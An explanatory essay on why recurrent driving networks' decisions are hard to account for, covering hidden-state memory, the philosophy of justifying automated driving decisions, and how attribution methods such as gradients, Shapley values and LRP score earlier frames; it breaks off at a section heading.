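# Recurrent neural networks and the justification of automated driving decisions

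## What is a recurrent driving network, and why are its decisions hard to account for?

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries an internal memory from each step to the next. In a moving car, it runs many steps a second. At each step, the network takes in camera images or a list of nearby objects, updates its memory, and computes a path or a steering command from the memory and the newest input. Engineers call the contents of the memory at a given moment the hidden state, which is a list of numbers. Anyone with access to the software can print the list, but the numbers have no labels, so a passenger or crash investigator who wants to know why the car braked cannot look up the reason there.

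### The driving pipeline and the end-to-end alternative

Engineers usually describe automated driving as a chain of four tasks. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the surrounding lanes, signs, vehicles and people. Prediction estimates where other road users will go next. Planning chooses a route, then a manoeuvre such as a lane change, then the exact path and speed. Control converts that path into steering, throttle and braking. Some papers divide the tasks slightly differently. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) treats prediction and planning as one task, while *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) counts localisation, the car's estimate of its own position, as a separate stage. The planner chooses the path and speed, and many questions about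 why a car acted as it did are about this part of the system.

The cars that succeeded in the American desert and city races of 2005 and 2007 used chains of this kind (Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues, *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems*, 2021). When something goes wrong, an engineer can check whether perception missed the cyclist or whether the planner had the cyclist in its data and still produced a bad path. But people choose what each module passes to the next, and Zablocki and colleagues point out that nobody has proved these choices are the best ones for driving. They add that such systems generalise poorly to situations the designers did not foresee, and that a mistake early in the chain spreads to the modules after it.

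An end-to-end model replaces most or all of the chain with one trained network that maps sensor data to a path, or straight to steering and speed. The idea dates from the late 1980s, when Dean Pomerleau trained a small network to follow a road. Training adjusts the whole network at once to improve its driving, so designers don't have to decide in advance what information perception should pass to the planner. But Kuznietsov and colleagues judge end-to-end networks much less interpretable than modular systems, whose errors they consider easier to trace.

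Developers disagree about how much that drawback matters. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, conceded in his talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (June 2026) that developers find modular systems easier to debug, but argued that these systems severely limit performance. Tesla's network also produces side outputs, such as detected vehicles and road boundaries, which engineers can inspect when the car does the wrong thing. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, warns in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems risk "black box failures", and it uses separate software to check every path its main system proposes. Waymo also trains its own driving model end to end, but according to the company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), that model still outputs readable items such as objects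 and road layout along the way. In commercial practice, modular and end-to-end systems therefore differ only in degree.

### A memory made of numbers

A single camera image does not show how fast anything is moving, or show a child who has just walked behind a parked van, so a planner needs some record of the past. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) describes two ways to supply one. Designers can feed the network a fixed number of recent frames at once, or they can pass the output of image-processing layers to a recurrent network, most often an LSTM, which carries information forward from frame to frame.

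In its simplest form a recurrent network applies the same two formulas at every time step t:

h_t = f(W h_(t-1) + U x_t + b)

y_t = g(V h_t)

Here x_t is the newest input, h_(t-1) is the hidden state from the previous step, h_t is the new hidden state, and y_t is the output, such as a steering angle. W, U and V are tables of weights, and b is a list of offsets. Training sets these values, and in an ordinary network they stay fixed while the car drives. The function f usually squashes each number into a limited range, and g converts the result into a form the car can use.

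Plain recurrent networks tend to lose information over long sequences. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a separate memory cell and three learned gates that control how much old content to keep, how much new content to write and how much to pass on. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) works similarly, with two gates and no separate cell.

A simple controller that remembers a single number can show how memory affects a driving decision. Let x_t be 1 when a pedestrian is visible and 0 otherwise. The memory is h_t = 0.8 h_(t-1) + x_t, and the car brakes whenever h_t is at least 0.5. Suppose the memory starts at zero and a pedestrian is visible to the camera in only one frame.

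| Frame | Pedestrian visible | Memory h_t | Car brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1 | yes |
| 2 | no | 0.8 | yes |
| 3 | no | 0.64 | yes |
| 4 | no | 0.512 | yes |
| 5 | no | 0.41 | no |

The car brakes for three frames in which the road looks empty, although no part has malfunctioned. A photograph taken at frame 4 would show a clear road and a braking car, but not the reason for the braking. The braking is sensible if the pedestrian has stepped behind a van and needless if the "pedestrian" was a reflection in a shop window, but the network's numbers are the same in both cases.

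The car keeps braking for longer after a longer sighting. After two consecutive frames with a pedestrian, the memory is 1.8 and the car brakes for five more empty frames. After a very long sighting, the memory is close to 5 and the car brakes for ten. Different histories can also leave almost the same memory. A single frame with a pedestrian three frames ago leaves a memory of 0.512, and three consecutive frames with a pedestrian that ended seven frames ago leave the same value to three decimal places. An investigator who recovered only that number could not tell which had happened.

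The toy controller's memory is a sum in which a sighting k frames ago counts for 0.8 to the power k, so anyone with the full record of inputs can calculate the exact share of every past frame. An LSTM or a GRU recomputes its gates at every step from the current input and memory instead of using a constant like 0.8, so the weight of an old sighting depends on everything that came after it. For a trained network, one can therefore only estimate which moment made the car brake.

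### Where the opacity comes from

Recurrent networks' decisions are hard to account for partly because the networks are so large. A recurrent layer with 512 memory units has 262,144 weights in W alone, and an LSTM of the same width has four tables of that size. Kuznietsov and colleagues observe that a system can be too large to trace even when every component is simple enough to read, so better labels on the parts would not fully solve the problem.

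Individual units of the hidden state also may not have identifiable meanings. Training rewards correct outputs, regardless of how the network stores information. The information "pedestrian on the left" may be spread across dozens of units, each of which also responds to wet roads or brake lights, so it is hard to recover by examining one unit at a time.

Memory makes a recurrent network's decisions harder to account for because they depend on earlier inputs as well as the current image. A network without memory produces the same output for the same image (unless its designers add randomness), so an engineer can test it one image at a time. A recurrent network can brake on one occasion and accelerate on another in front of identical images. To reproduce a decision, an engineer needs either the hidden state at that moment or every input since the memory was last at its starting value. Those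 inputs also depend on the car's own driving, because its movements affect what the cameras record next.

### Recurrence in driving from 2017 to 2021

Researchers first applied recurrent networks to steering. In August 2017, Chi and Mu, in *Deep Steering*, criticized leading models such as PilotNet for predicting the steering angle separately for each video frame, although driving is a "stateful process". They added LSTM units to a steering network and trained it on about six hours of human driving released by the education company Udacity. Two months later, Eraqi, Moustafa and Honer (2017), in *End-to-End Deep Learning for Steering Autonomous Vehicles Considering Temporal Dependencies*, reported that a network combining image layers with an LSTM had a steering error 35% lower than that of recent methods and steered 87% more stably. Both teams scored their networks against recordings of human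 steering. This is a weaker test than letting a network drive, because the network's small errors can't take the car in a recording off course.

ChauffeurNet, a planner from Waymo, drove a real car. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained it on 30 million examples of expert driving, equal to about 60 days of driving. They called it a recurrent neural network, but its recurrence differs from that of the steering controllers in a way that matters for explanation. A separate perception system supplies the recent past as a fixed set of top-down images showing the road, the traffic lights and other road users as boxes. The recurrent part then steps through the future, adding one point of the planned path at a time. Its memory is a single image, to which each step adds a 1 at the point just predicted. Bansal and colleagues describe this memory as explicitly crafted rather than learned, and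 a person can read it easily because it shows only the path so far. ChauffeurNet is therefore evidence that a recurrent planner can have a readable memory, but only because its designers had it store so little. The same project included a recurrent trajectory predictor, PerceptionRNN, which forecast step by step where every other road user would be.

Tesla used a recurrent network to keep a record of the car's surroundings. At *Tesla AI day 2021*, held that August, Andrej Karpathy, who led the vision team, explained that networks processing one instant at a time could not determine whether a car was parked or moving, or whether it was still there when passing traffic hid it. His team therefore stored image features in a queue. The network adds to the queue at short time intervals and also each time the car travels a set distance, so lane markings seen well before a junction are still available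 after a long wait at a red light. A recurrent "video module" then combines the stored features. Its hidden state is a two-dimensional grid representing the road surface, and the module updates only the cells near the car.

Karpathy showed pictures of that hidden state in which some channels visibly followed road centres and others followed edges, lines or the road surface. This is evidence that training can leave parts of a recurrent memory in a form people recognise, without anyone writing the labels in. However, Karpathy displayed only selected channels and an average over the first ten, which leaves the rest of the memory unexamined. The module also served perception, so the pictures show what the memory held about the road but not which of those contents influenced the car's driving.

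### What driving systems use in 2025 and 2026

Most of the largest driving models of 2026 are transformers rather than recurrent networks. A transformer is built around attention, a calculation that weighs the items in its input against one another and blends them accordingly. The British company Wayve trains a single transformer-based model for the whole driving task, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, a journalist's comparison of the leading companies. *Driving on Registers* (2026), published at a major computer vision conference, describes a planner that uses only a simple transformer design and condenses each camera's view into a few summary items. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* presents one of the largest models, Alpamayo 2 Super, which has a backbone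 of 32 billion parameters. It is an open vision-language-action model, which takes in images and produces both text and a driving path.

A transformer that works on a fixed window of frames is not a recurrent network. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a typical case, in which the planner uses a summary of five past frames from the front camera. An investigator can therefore list every image that went into the summary. The network's size and scattered features still cause as much trouble as in any large network. Methods that trace a decision back through a changing hidden state are of little use here, but methods that score inputs still work fairly well.

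Many research planners, however, combine attention with some form of carried memory. *Don't Shake the Wheel* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2025) presents MomAD, a system designed to prevent the twitching that occurs when a planner draws up a new path at every step. MomAD's memory holds its earlier candidate plans rather than information about the road. It passes the plans from the previous step through an LSTM, and the current plan draws on the result through attention.

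Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Not All History Helps*, found a fault in that memory which closely resembles the toy controller's behaviour. In one recorded scene, MomAD and their own planner both produced paths close to the human driver's for the first three seconds. MomAD then held to an outdated plan, and by the sixth second its path overlapped another vehicle's position. No collision took place, since this was a planned path laid over a recording, and Liu and colleagues naturally picked a scene that favours their own system. But across the test set, their planner's collision rate at six seconds was also about 13% lower than that of MomAD as they rebuilt it. They also got better results from remembering one past step than two or four. Memory that persists after its cause has gone makes the toy controller brake needlessly, whereas here it causes a failure to react when traffic changes,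 which is more dangerous.

Their remedy uses a state-space model, a family whose best-known design is Mamba. The basic state-space update is h_t = A h_(t-1) + B x_t, which is the recurrent formula without the squashing function f. The toy controller is a one-number example with A = 0.8 and B = 1. Mamba makes the update depend on the current input, so the network can keep old content at one moment and discard it at the next, much as an LSTM does with its gates. Engineers like state-space models because the computation they need grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, while the computation for standard attention grows with the square of the length. *DriveMamba* (2026) gives this as a reason for building a whole driving decoder from state-space models. *MomADv2* (2026) uses a state-space model to filter remembered plans.

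How recurrent these systems are depends on what their steps represent. The planner of Liu and colleagues stores each updated plan and uses it in the next planning cycle, so its memory runs through time and it fits the definition of a recurrent network. DriveMamba handles camera views, driving tasks and time in one decoder, and a step of its recurrence need not be a step in time. An explanation method built for LSTMs needs some adaptation for either system, and for DriveMamba it may explain something other than what an investigator asked about.

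Among current systems, recurrent world models are the most similar to the classic recurrent controller. A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will develop, which lets developers train a driving policy on imagined traffic instead of real traffic. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) uses a hidden state that "summarizes past information" and computes it as h_t = f(h_(t-1), z_(t-1), a_(t-1)), where f is a recurrent network, a is the car's last action and z is a second set of numbers that represents uncertainty. *Crisp-Drive* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs two GRUs side by side, one for the car's own motion and one for the surrounding scene, and the policy chooses its action from the combined state. In the Bench2Drive simulator, the system successfully completed 63.21% of its test routes, over ten percentage points more than the best rival world model tested. It was also run on a low-speed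 automated vehicle. Results about hidden states apply directly to these systems. Unlike the 2017 controllers, however, they draw z at random from a learned distribution, so replaying a decision exactly requires the drawn value as well as the inputs.

Published accounts do not establish whether the cars that carry the most passengers use recurrent networks. Waymo states that its encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data "over time" but does not describe how the encoder stores earlier information. Elluswamy illustrated the scale of Tesla's problem with an example in which 30 seconds of history contains about two billion input items, which the network must reduce to two outputs, steering and acceleration. He added that this was not the exact configuration, and he did not specify whether the network keeps a recurrent memory. Anyone who applies research on recurrent networks to either fleet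 must therefore make an assumption about the design that only the company can confirm.

### How researchers sort explanation methods

Most of the methods that researchers have tried on such networks can be sorted by when the explanation enters and how much it covers. A post hoc method works on a network that is already trained, while a built-in method changes the design so that people can follow some or all of the network itself. A local explanation covers one decision, such as a single act of braking, and a global one covers the whole model. Attribution, which scores each input or moment for its share in a decision, is post hoc and usually local. Surrogate models and rule extraction, which replace the network with something simpler to read, are post hoc and usually global. Concept layers and very small designs such as liquid networks are built in, and so are attention maps that a controller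 computes as part of choosing an action. Zablocki and colleagues argue that a transparent system's explanation is faithful by design, but that a post hoc explanation may be shaped by how well it persuades people rather than by how the network reached its output. Recurrence increases this risk, because a heat map over the current image can look convincing even when the cause of the braking lies in a frame several steps earlier, which the map doesn't show.

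## What would count as a justification that others can assess?

If engineers could find the earlier frame that a heat map leaves out and establish exactly what made a recurrent network brake, they would have an explanation of the braking. To give a justification, they would still need to show why braking was right or acceptable by some standard.

A car might brake hard on a clear motorway and nearly be hit by a lorry behind it. Engineers might then find that the car braked because its network registered a stopped vehicle in the lane. That explanation can be true even though no vehicle was there and the braking was wrong. Road tests of the Concept-Wrapper Network, covered in a later section, produced a phantom stopped vehicle. A car can also do the right thing for a bad reason. It may stop in time for a child because the network reacted to the child's shadow, so it can't be relied on to stop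 for the next child on a cloudy day.

The motorway braking was wrong on the facts, because the lane was empty. It may be more defensible on the evidence available to the car, since the camera images may have contained something so like the back of a van that a careful human driver would have braked too. Anyone justifying a driving decision has to make clear whether they are judging it by the facts or by the evidence the car had.

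### Reasons that move and reasons that justify

Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, which move an agent to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act by some standard. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, illustrate the difference with John, who gives blood because he wants the blood service to test him for a disease. His wish fully explains the donation but justifies it poorly, because his doctor could have tested him without putting other patients at risk.

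A motivating reason can also be false. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of someone who eats spinach in the mistaken belief that it is a good source of iron. The belief still explains the eating, just as the phantom vehicle explains the braking. A driving network has no beliefs in the ordinary sense, so Baum and colleagues define a system's motivating reasons more loosely, as the information that helped determine its output. For a recurrent network, that includes whatever the hidden state has kept from earlier frames.

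### The case for trusting a model that nobody can explain

Babic and colleagues think that research on explainable AI has pursued the wrong kind of reason. Post hoc methods are meant to give motivating reasons. One well-known method, LIME, takes a single decision, such as a bank's refusal to lend to a man called Steve, and fits a simple linear model that gives the same answer in his case. The bank can then tell Steve that his debts counted against him. But the linear model is not the model the bank used to refuse him, and another applicant would get a different linear model. Babic and colleagues compare it to a straight line that touches a curve at one point but cannot follow it everywhere. They make the same complaint about SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory to divide the credit for an output among the inputs. They think such methods give normative reasons at most, and not good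 ones, because the fitting procedure doesn't reliably track what matters morally.

Babic and colleagues would prefer people to ask directly whether a decision is justified, and they defend this with two analogies. Patients have trusted paracetamol for decades, although scientists still do not fully understand how it relieves pain, because they trust the clinical trials and the institutions behind them. And when an American appeals judge reviews a ruling, he or she asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, whatever the trial judge was actually thinking. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if they cannot explain it. By "justifiable" they mean that there is an acceptable ethical case for how the model's use distributes expected benefits and harms.

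Their examples come mostly from medicine, lending and law, and none involves a recurrent network. The argument still applies, because it depends only on the model being unreadable. Their criticism of LIME may even be stronger for a recurrent network if LIME's simple model is fitted around the current image alone.

The analogies fit driving less well. Trials justify giving paracetamol to patients in general, and a good safety record might justify putting a fleet on the road, a possibility that a later section examines. But the record would not show that this car was right to brake on this motorway. An appeals judge works from a written opinion and settled facts, whereas a driving network produces no such document and the facts of a crash may be in dispute.

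Babic and colleagues concede in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal. The car that stopped because of a shadow raises a similar problem, because the stop looks faultless until someone discovers its cause. Anyone who wants to predict what the car will do next time therefore needs to know its motivating reasons, even if they aren't needed to judge the single stop.

However, nobody needs an account of everything a car does. Robbins (2019) argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that a decision needs explaining because of the harm it could do, not because of the kind of entity that makes it. A car constantly makes tiny steering corrections, and justifying each would be pointless, but a crash should be explained. Similarly, Babic and colleagues would not expect justifications for an automated trading system's individual trades, but they would for decisions with very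 severe consequences. For cases in between, they suggest letting people apply for a justification.

Robbins goes further and would not use machine learning for any decision that needs an explanation. He argues that an explanation is useful only to people who already know which considerations are acceptable, and that those people could program the considerations by hand. Babic and colleagues reply that people can agree on the considerations without knowing how much weight each deserves. Their reply is convincing for driving. Most drivers could list what matters when merging onto a motorway, but few could write down how to weigh a closing gap against the speed of an approaching lorry.

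### Does a responsible human need the system's reasons?

Baum and colleagues come close to the opposite conclusion. They want a human to make the final decision with the software's advice, because they worry that nobody will be responsible when an automated decision does harm. In their main example, hiring software ranks April, a Black woman, last because of her race and gender. If the software decides alone, rather than advising the personnel manager, Herbert, April has nobody to blame, and nobody at the company has much incentive to be careful. Blaming the developers often fails, since many people contributed, perhaps none of them could have foreseen this output, and the system may be the best that anyone could build.

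Herbert's presence is not enough by itself, because people are responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing. If Herbert follows an unexplained recommendation, he knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her. His position is worse when he disagrees with the software. He had April among his top three, and he cannot tell whether the software is biased or has picked up a pattern that he missed, so following it or overriding it would be equally arbitrary. If he knew the reasons for the recommendation, he could work out whether the disagreement is about the facts or about how they bear on the decision.

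A safety driver, who sits in a test car to take over when necessary, could use the same distinction. If the car brakes for a stopped vehicle when the lane is plainly empty, the disagreement is about a fact. If the car brakes for a plastic bag that is in the lane, the disagreement is about whether a bag is a good reason to brake. However, the safety driver may have only a second to think about it, while Herbert has an afternoon.

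Baum and colleagues accept this limit, granting that driving may leave too little time for a handover, let alone one with an explanation. They add that it may be permissible to leave some responsibility gaps open if automated cars prove clearly better than human drivers. In a driverless taxi, nobody is in Herbert's position. Their main argument therefore does not show that a driverless car must produce reasons while it drives.

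A version of the argument still holds if other people fill Herbert's role. An engineer decides whether to release a software update, a manager decides whether to keep the fleet running after a phantom braking incident, and an official decides whether to renew a permit. They have days or weeks to decide, and they know what they are permitting only if they know why the cars behave as they do. Explanations also weaken the excuse that nobody could have foreseen the harm, because a company with a faithful account of one phantom braking incident can foresee the next. Baum and colleagues mention explanation after the fact as another possible route to responsibility but do not develop it.

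The engineer and the manager are responsible in a more limited way than Herbert. They answer for letting cars drive in a certain way, but not for the particular manoeuvre that hurt someone. Compensation is a separate matter. Baum and colleagues point out that the law can make a car's registered keeper strictly liable, meaning liable without fault, so victims could be paid even if nobody could explain the crash.

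### What the people affected can ask for

The people a car carries or hits have their own claim to reasons for its decisions. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, argues that responsible people must know what they are doing and must also be able to answer to those whom their actions affect, a duty he calls answerability. He assigns this duty to the humans who develop and use the system, and the machine's explanations can only help them answer. In his account, the person answering selects what the other person wants and needs to know, and does not have to give a complete chain of causes, which people do not expect from one another either.

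An Uber test car with a human operator on board killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Baum and colleagues call the operator the most obvious candidate for blame, though not the only one. Coeckelbergh's candidates include the software developers, the carmaker, Uber, the car's user, the pedestrian and the state regulator. Answerability is useful in such a case because it does not depend on finding one culprit. Uber could owe the pedestrian's family an answer even if others were mostly to blame.

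Coeckelbergh worries about systems that act so fast that the question "Why?" always comes too late, such as automated trading and some military systems, and he asks whether society should allow them. A car also acts too fast for discussion, but very few of its decisions hurt anyone, so a company has time to answer for each one that does. Answerability therefore works better than Baum and colleagues' argument when nobody is supervising the car. But the company can answer for a decision only if it keeps the records needed to reproduce it.

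### The double-standard objection

Human drivers are not transparent either. Someone who tells the police "I braked because I saw something move" may have come up with that reason afterwards. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports a similar explanation from the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, that people wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) makes the point with hiring committees, which explain a rejection by citing weak references rather than by describing the neurons of their members.

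This objection works well against anyone who demands a full trace of a network's arithmetic. It is weaker against a modest demand for reasons, partly because humans and networks are opaque in different ways. Hill replies in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that human opacity is stable, similar from person to person and fairly safe, whereas AI systems differ widely and change fast. Hill's examples are AI catastrophes and new forms of discrimination, but the reply also applies to traffic. An examiner can license a person after a short test because that person's eyes and reflexes resemble those of millions of other drivers. A network that passes the same test may still brake for a reflection that no human would mistake for an obstacle, and one software update can change how every car in a fleet drives.

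According to *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), having to give reasons slows human deciders down and exposes them to the judgement of others, while a prediction algorithm makes no use of the explanations that people generate for its outputs. A driver who claims always to slow down near schools has made a commitment that others can hold them to, but a sentence on a dashboard screen commits the network to nothing. This difference is a reason not to treat the two alike, and not to expect explanations by themselves to make a car drive better. Any improvement has to come from people who read the explanations and change the system.

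A stricter standard is also easier to meet for a network than for a person, because engineers can copy a network, restore its memory and replay a scene with one thing changed. They are also responsible for its design in a way that nobody is responsible for the design of a human brain. Coeckelbergh mentions the crash of Lion Air flight 610, in which a faulty sensor may have played a part. If investigators learned only that the flight software pushed the nose down because it registered the nose as too high, they would still ask why it registered that and why the designers let one sensor matter so much. The same kind of question applies to the phantom vehicle on the motorway.

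Zerilli argues in *Explaining machine learning decisions* that an explanation in everyday terms of beliefs and goals is often enough to judge whether a decision was justified, as long as it tracks the system's behaviour, even if it does not describe the real computation. Much of this seems right. "It slows down when a pedestrian is close to the kerb" is useful to someone who knows nothing about weights. But the explanation also has to hold in situations that nobody has tried yet, including different histories that lead up to the same image. To check this, someone has to remove the pedestrian or change the earlier frames and see whether the car still slows down. An explanation that passes such checks is faithful in the sense that matters here, because it identifies what the decision depended on, even if it does not describe the arithmetic.

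### Four tests for an account of a driving decision

Together, these arguments suggest four tests. The list is a synthesis made for driving, not a published standard or something any of these philosophers proposes.

1. The account is faithful, so whatever it gives as the network's reason really did affect the decision.
2. The people it is meant for can understand it.
3. It implies something that a person other than its author can check.
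4. It connects the action to a standard of good driving.

Faithfulness matters only when an account is about the network's reasons. "The car kept a two-second gap and stopped before the line" describes only the car's behaviour, so anyone with the video can assess it. The tests therefore allow the justifications without explanation that Babic and colleagues favour.

The standard could be traffic law, a minimum following distance or the conduct of a reasonable driver. J. K. Gurney's 2017 chapter on "imputing driverhood", which *Not in Control, but Liable?* cites, is about applying a reasonable-driver standard to crashes caused by autonomous vehicles. Standards can conflict. For example, a very slow car may obey the law but endanger the traffic behind it. Babic and colleagues warn about decision-makers who change their criteria midway. A company would raise the same concern if it justified one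 stop by the traffic code and the next by passenger comfort.

Here is how three possible accounts of the motorway braking would fare.

| Account | Faithful | Understandable | Checkable | Tied to a standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unit 212 of the hidden state passed 0.5." | Yes, if changing the unit stops the braking | To engineers only | Yes, by replay | No |
| "The car slowed down for safety." | Unknown | Yes | No | Only vaguely |
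| "The network registered a stopped vehicle 40 metres ahead. The lidar recorded nothing there, and a careful driver would not have braked." | Yes, if removing the phantom stops the braking | Yes | Yes, against the sensor logs | Yes |

The third account can pass all four tests even though it shows that the braking was wrong. An assessable account lets other people judge the car's decision, and they may conclude that it was wrong.

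### Who does the assessing

Different people need different accounts of the same event. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) says that people who use a system's output must be able to defend their decisions, and that people subject to those decisions must be able to evaluate them critically. Driving involves at least six kinds of assessor.

| Assessor | Question | What they need |
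|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Is the car coping? | A short, plain reason, such as a cyclist ahead, that a look out of the window can confirm |
| Safety driver | Should I take over now? | What the car has registered and what it will do next, readable at a glance |
| Engineer | Will it happen again? | The inputs, moments and memory that caused the action, and a way to replay it with changes |
| Crash investigator | What happened, and in what order? | Time-stamped sensor data, plus the hidden state or the means to recompute it |
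| Regulator | Is the whole fleet acceptable? | Patterns across many decisions, judged by a standard fixed in advance |
| Court | Did the conduct meet the legal standard, and who answers for it? | Evidence that the other side's experts can test and a judge or jury can follow |

A one-line reason given to a passenger leaves out nearly everything an engineer needs, and a safety driver with a second to react could not use the engineer's replay. Zerilli notes a widely held view that a simple explanation should ideally rest on a fuller and more faithful one. On that view, the passenger's sentence would summarize a record that the engineer and the investigator can examine in full.

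Access to that record matters as much as its content. A passenger can check "cyclist ahead" without help, but an investigator who wants to remove the phantom vehicle and rerun the network needs the network itself, which usually only the company has. If only the company can run that test, its account of the braking may be faithful, but outsiders have to trust the company.

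## Can attribution show which inputs and moments drove a decision?

An engineer who has the network and a recording of the drive can score how much each input, or each earlier moment, contributed to a decision. Attribution methods compute these scores in different ways, and for a network with memory they can attribute the same decision to different frames. The toy controller from the first section is simple enough for a reader to check the scores by hand. With one pedestrian sighting at frame 1, its memory at frame 4 is 0.512, just above the braking threshold of 0.5, so the car brakes on a road that looks empty.

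### Sensitivity and contribution

The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output f changes when one input x_i changes slightly:

R_i = |∂f/∂x_i|

Written out in full, the toy controller's memory at frame 4 is

h_4 = x_4 + 0.8 x_3 + 0.64 x_2 + 0.512 x_1

so the gradient is 1 for the current frame and 0.512 for the frame with the pedestrian. The highest score goes to an empty picture. This is correct in its way, because a pedestrian appearing now would add more to the memory than one who appeared three frames ago, but it does not explain the braking.

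A common variation multiplies the gradient by the value of the input:

R_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

This gives 0 for the current frame and 0.512 for the sighting, which accounts for the entire memory. The plain gradient measures sensitivity and gradient times input measures contribution, but a heat map labelled "importance" could show either. A passenger who asks why the car is braking needs to know the contribution, while an engineer worried about what a reflection in the next frame might do needs to know the sensitivity.

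Gradient times input always assigns a score of zero to an input of zero, which is a problem when the reason for an action is that something is absent. At frame 5 the toy car stops braking because no pedestrian has appeared for four frames, yet those four frames all score zero.

Gradients can also be misleading for old inputs. In the toy controller's memory, a sighting 30 frames ago has a weight of 0.8 to the power 30, or about 0.001, so its tiny score correctly reflects how little effect it still has. But a gradient can also be tiny because the memory has reached its limit. Suppose another controller updates its memory by h_t = tanh(5h_(t-1) + 5x_t), where tanh squashes any number into the range from -1 to 1. One sighting pushes the memory to 0.9999, and it stays there. Without the sighting, the memory would be 0 and the car would not brake. Yet three frames later, the gradient for the sighting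 is less than a trillionth, because a slight change in the input hardly moves a memory so close to its limit. Multiplying the gradient by the input, which is 1, leaves it unchanged.

### Measuring against a baseline

Integrated gradients avoid this trap by starting from a baseline x', an input that represents "nothing there", and averaging the gradient along the way from the baseline to the real input:

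R_i = (x_i - x'_i) ∫ ∂f/∂x_i (x' + α(x - x')) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

The scores add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. In the locked controller, the sighting therefore gets the full 0.9999.

The attribution depends on the baseline. Zero is an obvious choice for a yes-or-no input such as whether a pedestrian is visible. For camera input, people often use a black image, but this could also be a tunnel at night, and a network may react to it.

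The game-theory formula behind SHAP gives each input a Shapley value. It treats the inputs as players who join a game one at a time, and each player's score is the average change in the output when that player joins, taken over all possible orders:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n - |S| - 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) - v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S runs over every subset of inputs that leaves out input i, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S keep their real values. For the toy controller's memory, the Shapley value of the single sighting is again 0.512.

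Braking, however, is a yes-or-no decision, and the averages leave out part of how it is made. Suppose the camera detects a pedestrian in both frame 1 and frame 2. At frame 4, the first sighting contributes 0.512 to the memory and the second contributes 0.64. The table compares the toy controller with one that has a higher threshold and brakes only when the memory reaches 1.

| Sightings kept | Memory at frame 4 | Brakes at 0.5 | Brakes at 1 |
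|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | no | no |
| Frame 1 only | 0.512 | yes | no |
| Frame 2 only | 0.64 | yes | no |
| Both | 1.152 | yes | yes |
| Shapley value of each sighting | | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Shapley values are one half for each sighting in both the toy controller, where either sighting alone was enough, and the reluctant controller, where both were necessary. An investigator therefore cannot tell from these values whether the car would still have braked without a reflection in frame 1.

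Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, give a similar example in which a model computes X_1 + 2 X_2 X_3 and all three inputs are 1. With a baseline of zero, each input has a Shapley value of 1, although setting X_2 or X_3 to zero lowers the output by 2 and setting X_1 to zero lowers it by only 1. Such products are common in LSTMs, whose gates multiply the contents of the memory. Sivill and Flach propose giving inputs that interact a joint score. The two sightings would then share a score of 1, which is accurate but still does not show whether one sighting would have been enough.

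### Relevance through LSTM gates

Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to how much each one supplied:

R_j = Σ_s [ a_j w_js / Σ_k a_k w_ks ] · R_s

where a_j is the activity of neuron j and w_js is the weight of its connection to neuron s. In practice a small constant keeps the denominator away from zero. Apart from what that constant and the network's offsets absorb, the total stays the same from layer to layer.

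This rule covers sums, but the memory cell of an LSTM also contains products:

c_t = f_t · c_(t-1) + i_t · z_t

Here z_t is the new content, the input gate i_t controls how much of it the cell stores, and the forget gate f_t controls how much old memory the cell keeps. The method needs a rule for splitting relevance between a gate and the content it multiplies. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) introduced one, and the version now in use assigns all the relevance to the content and none to the gate. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, defend the rule by arguing that gates are meant to control the flow of information without being information themselves. They also derive it mathematically, though the derivation is exact only if the tanh functions in the LSTM are replaced by simpler ones.

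In a simplified LSTM whose new content depends only on the current input, the relevance of something stored k steps ago is proportional to the stored amount multiplied by the k forget gates since then. If every forget gate is 0.8 and k is 3, the gates' product is 0.512, which equals the toy controller's weight.

Suppose a flashing warning light holds the forget gate near 1, so that the network retains a pedestrian sighting it would otherwise have lost, and the car brakes. The car would not have braked without the light, but the rule credits the pedestrian and assigns the light no credit for its effect on the gate. A crash investigator who relied on the scores might therefore never examine the light.

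Arras and colleagues also suggest changing the network to suit the method, for instance by fixing the forget gate at 1 so that relevance does not fade with time. That may be acceptable for some tasks, but in the toy controller it would make the car brake forever after a single sighting.

### How the methods did on trained recurrent networks

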